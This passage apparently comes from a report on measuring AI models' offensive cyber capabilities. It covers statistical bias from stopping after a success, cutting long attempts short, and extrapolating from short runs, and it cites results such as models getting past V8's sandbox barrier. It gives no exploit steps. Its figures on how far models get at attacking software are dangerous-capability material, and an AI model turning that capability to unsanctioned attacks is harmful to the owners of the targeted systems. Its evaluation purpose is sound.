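The average recorded rate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.125 × 33% = 67%, although the true rate is 50%.

Dividing all successes by all attempts fixes this if every task has the same success probability, but not if some tasks are harder than others. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, each task it solves takes one attempt and each task it fails takes three. The tester records one success for every four attempts, or 25%, when the true average is 50%.

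The first attempt at each task still gives an unbiased estimate of pass@1. Stopping after a success has no effect on pass@3, because further attempts can't change whether at least one succeeds. In the table's example, it reduces the average number of attempts from 3 to 1.75. The rule is therefore a good way to measure what an attacker with three tries could do, as long as nobody reports the result as the success rate of one attempt.

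### Giving up on an attempt

Long failed attempts can use much of the budget, so testers may want to stop them early. In DeepRed, models made most of their progress in the first 20 of 60 permitted steps, then tended to get lost. If every step adds the same amount of text and the model rereads all of it each time, stopping at step 20 instead of step 60 reduces the total input by almost 90%, though caching makes the dollar saving smaller.

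The same rule could badly undercount a stronger model's successes. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically completed its successful attacks between turns 110 and 200 of 300. A tester who stopped at turn 100 because weaker models had achieved little after that point would have missed most or all of them.

Continuing a random selection of the unpromising attempts avoids this bias. Suppose that 60 of 100 attempts look unpromising after 100 turns. The tester continues the other 40, of which 30 succeed, and a random 20 of the 60, of which 1 succeeds. Those 20 represent all 60, so the 1 success counts as 3 and the estimated success rate is 33%. Stopping the remaining 40 unpromising attempts saves the turns they would have used, but it makes the estimate noisier because each result from the 20 counts three times.

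In open-ended tests, the best time to stop depends on the target as well as the model. *From Controlled to the Wild* found that Claude Code discovered real flaws at a fairly steady rate on average. But in one run on a payment application, false reports accumulated rapidly in the second half while the number of real findings levelled off.

A tester can also run short attempts and extrapolate the curve of score against budget, but models that start out alike may level off at different scores. Early stages are an equally uncertain guide to later ones. Lee and Brumley write that each stage takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, but they also report that Mythos Preview's successful attempts reached successive stages at about turns 40, 60 and 110 to 200.

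The chance of getting from one stage to the next also differs between models. GPT-5.5 gained control inside V8's barrier on 13 flaws and got past the barrier on 2 of them. Mythos Preview gained such control on 35 flaws and got past the barrier on 21, compared with the 5 or so that GPT-5.5's rate would predict.
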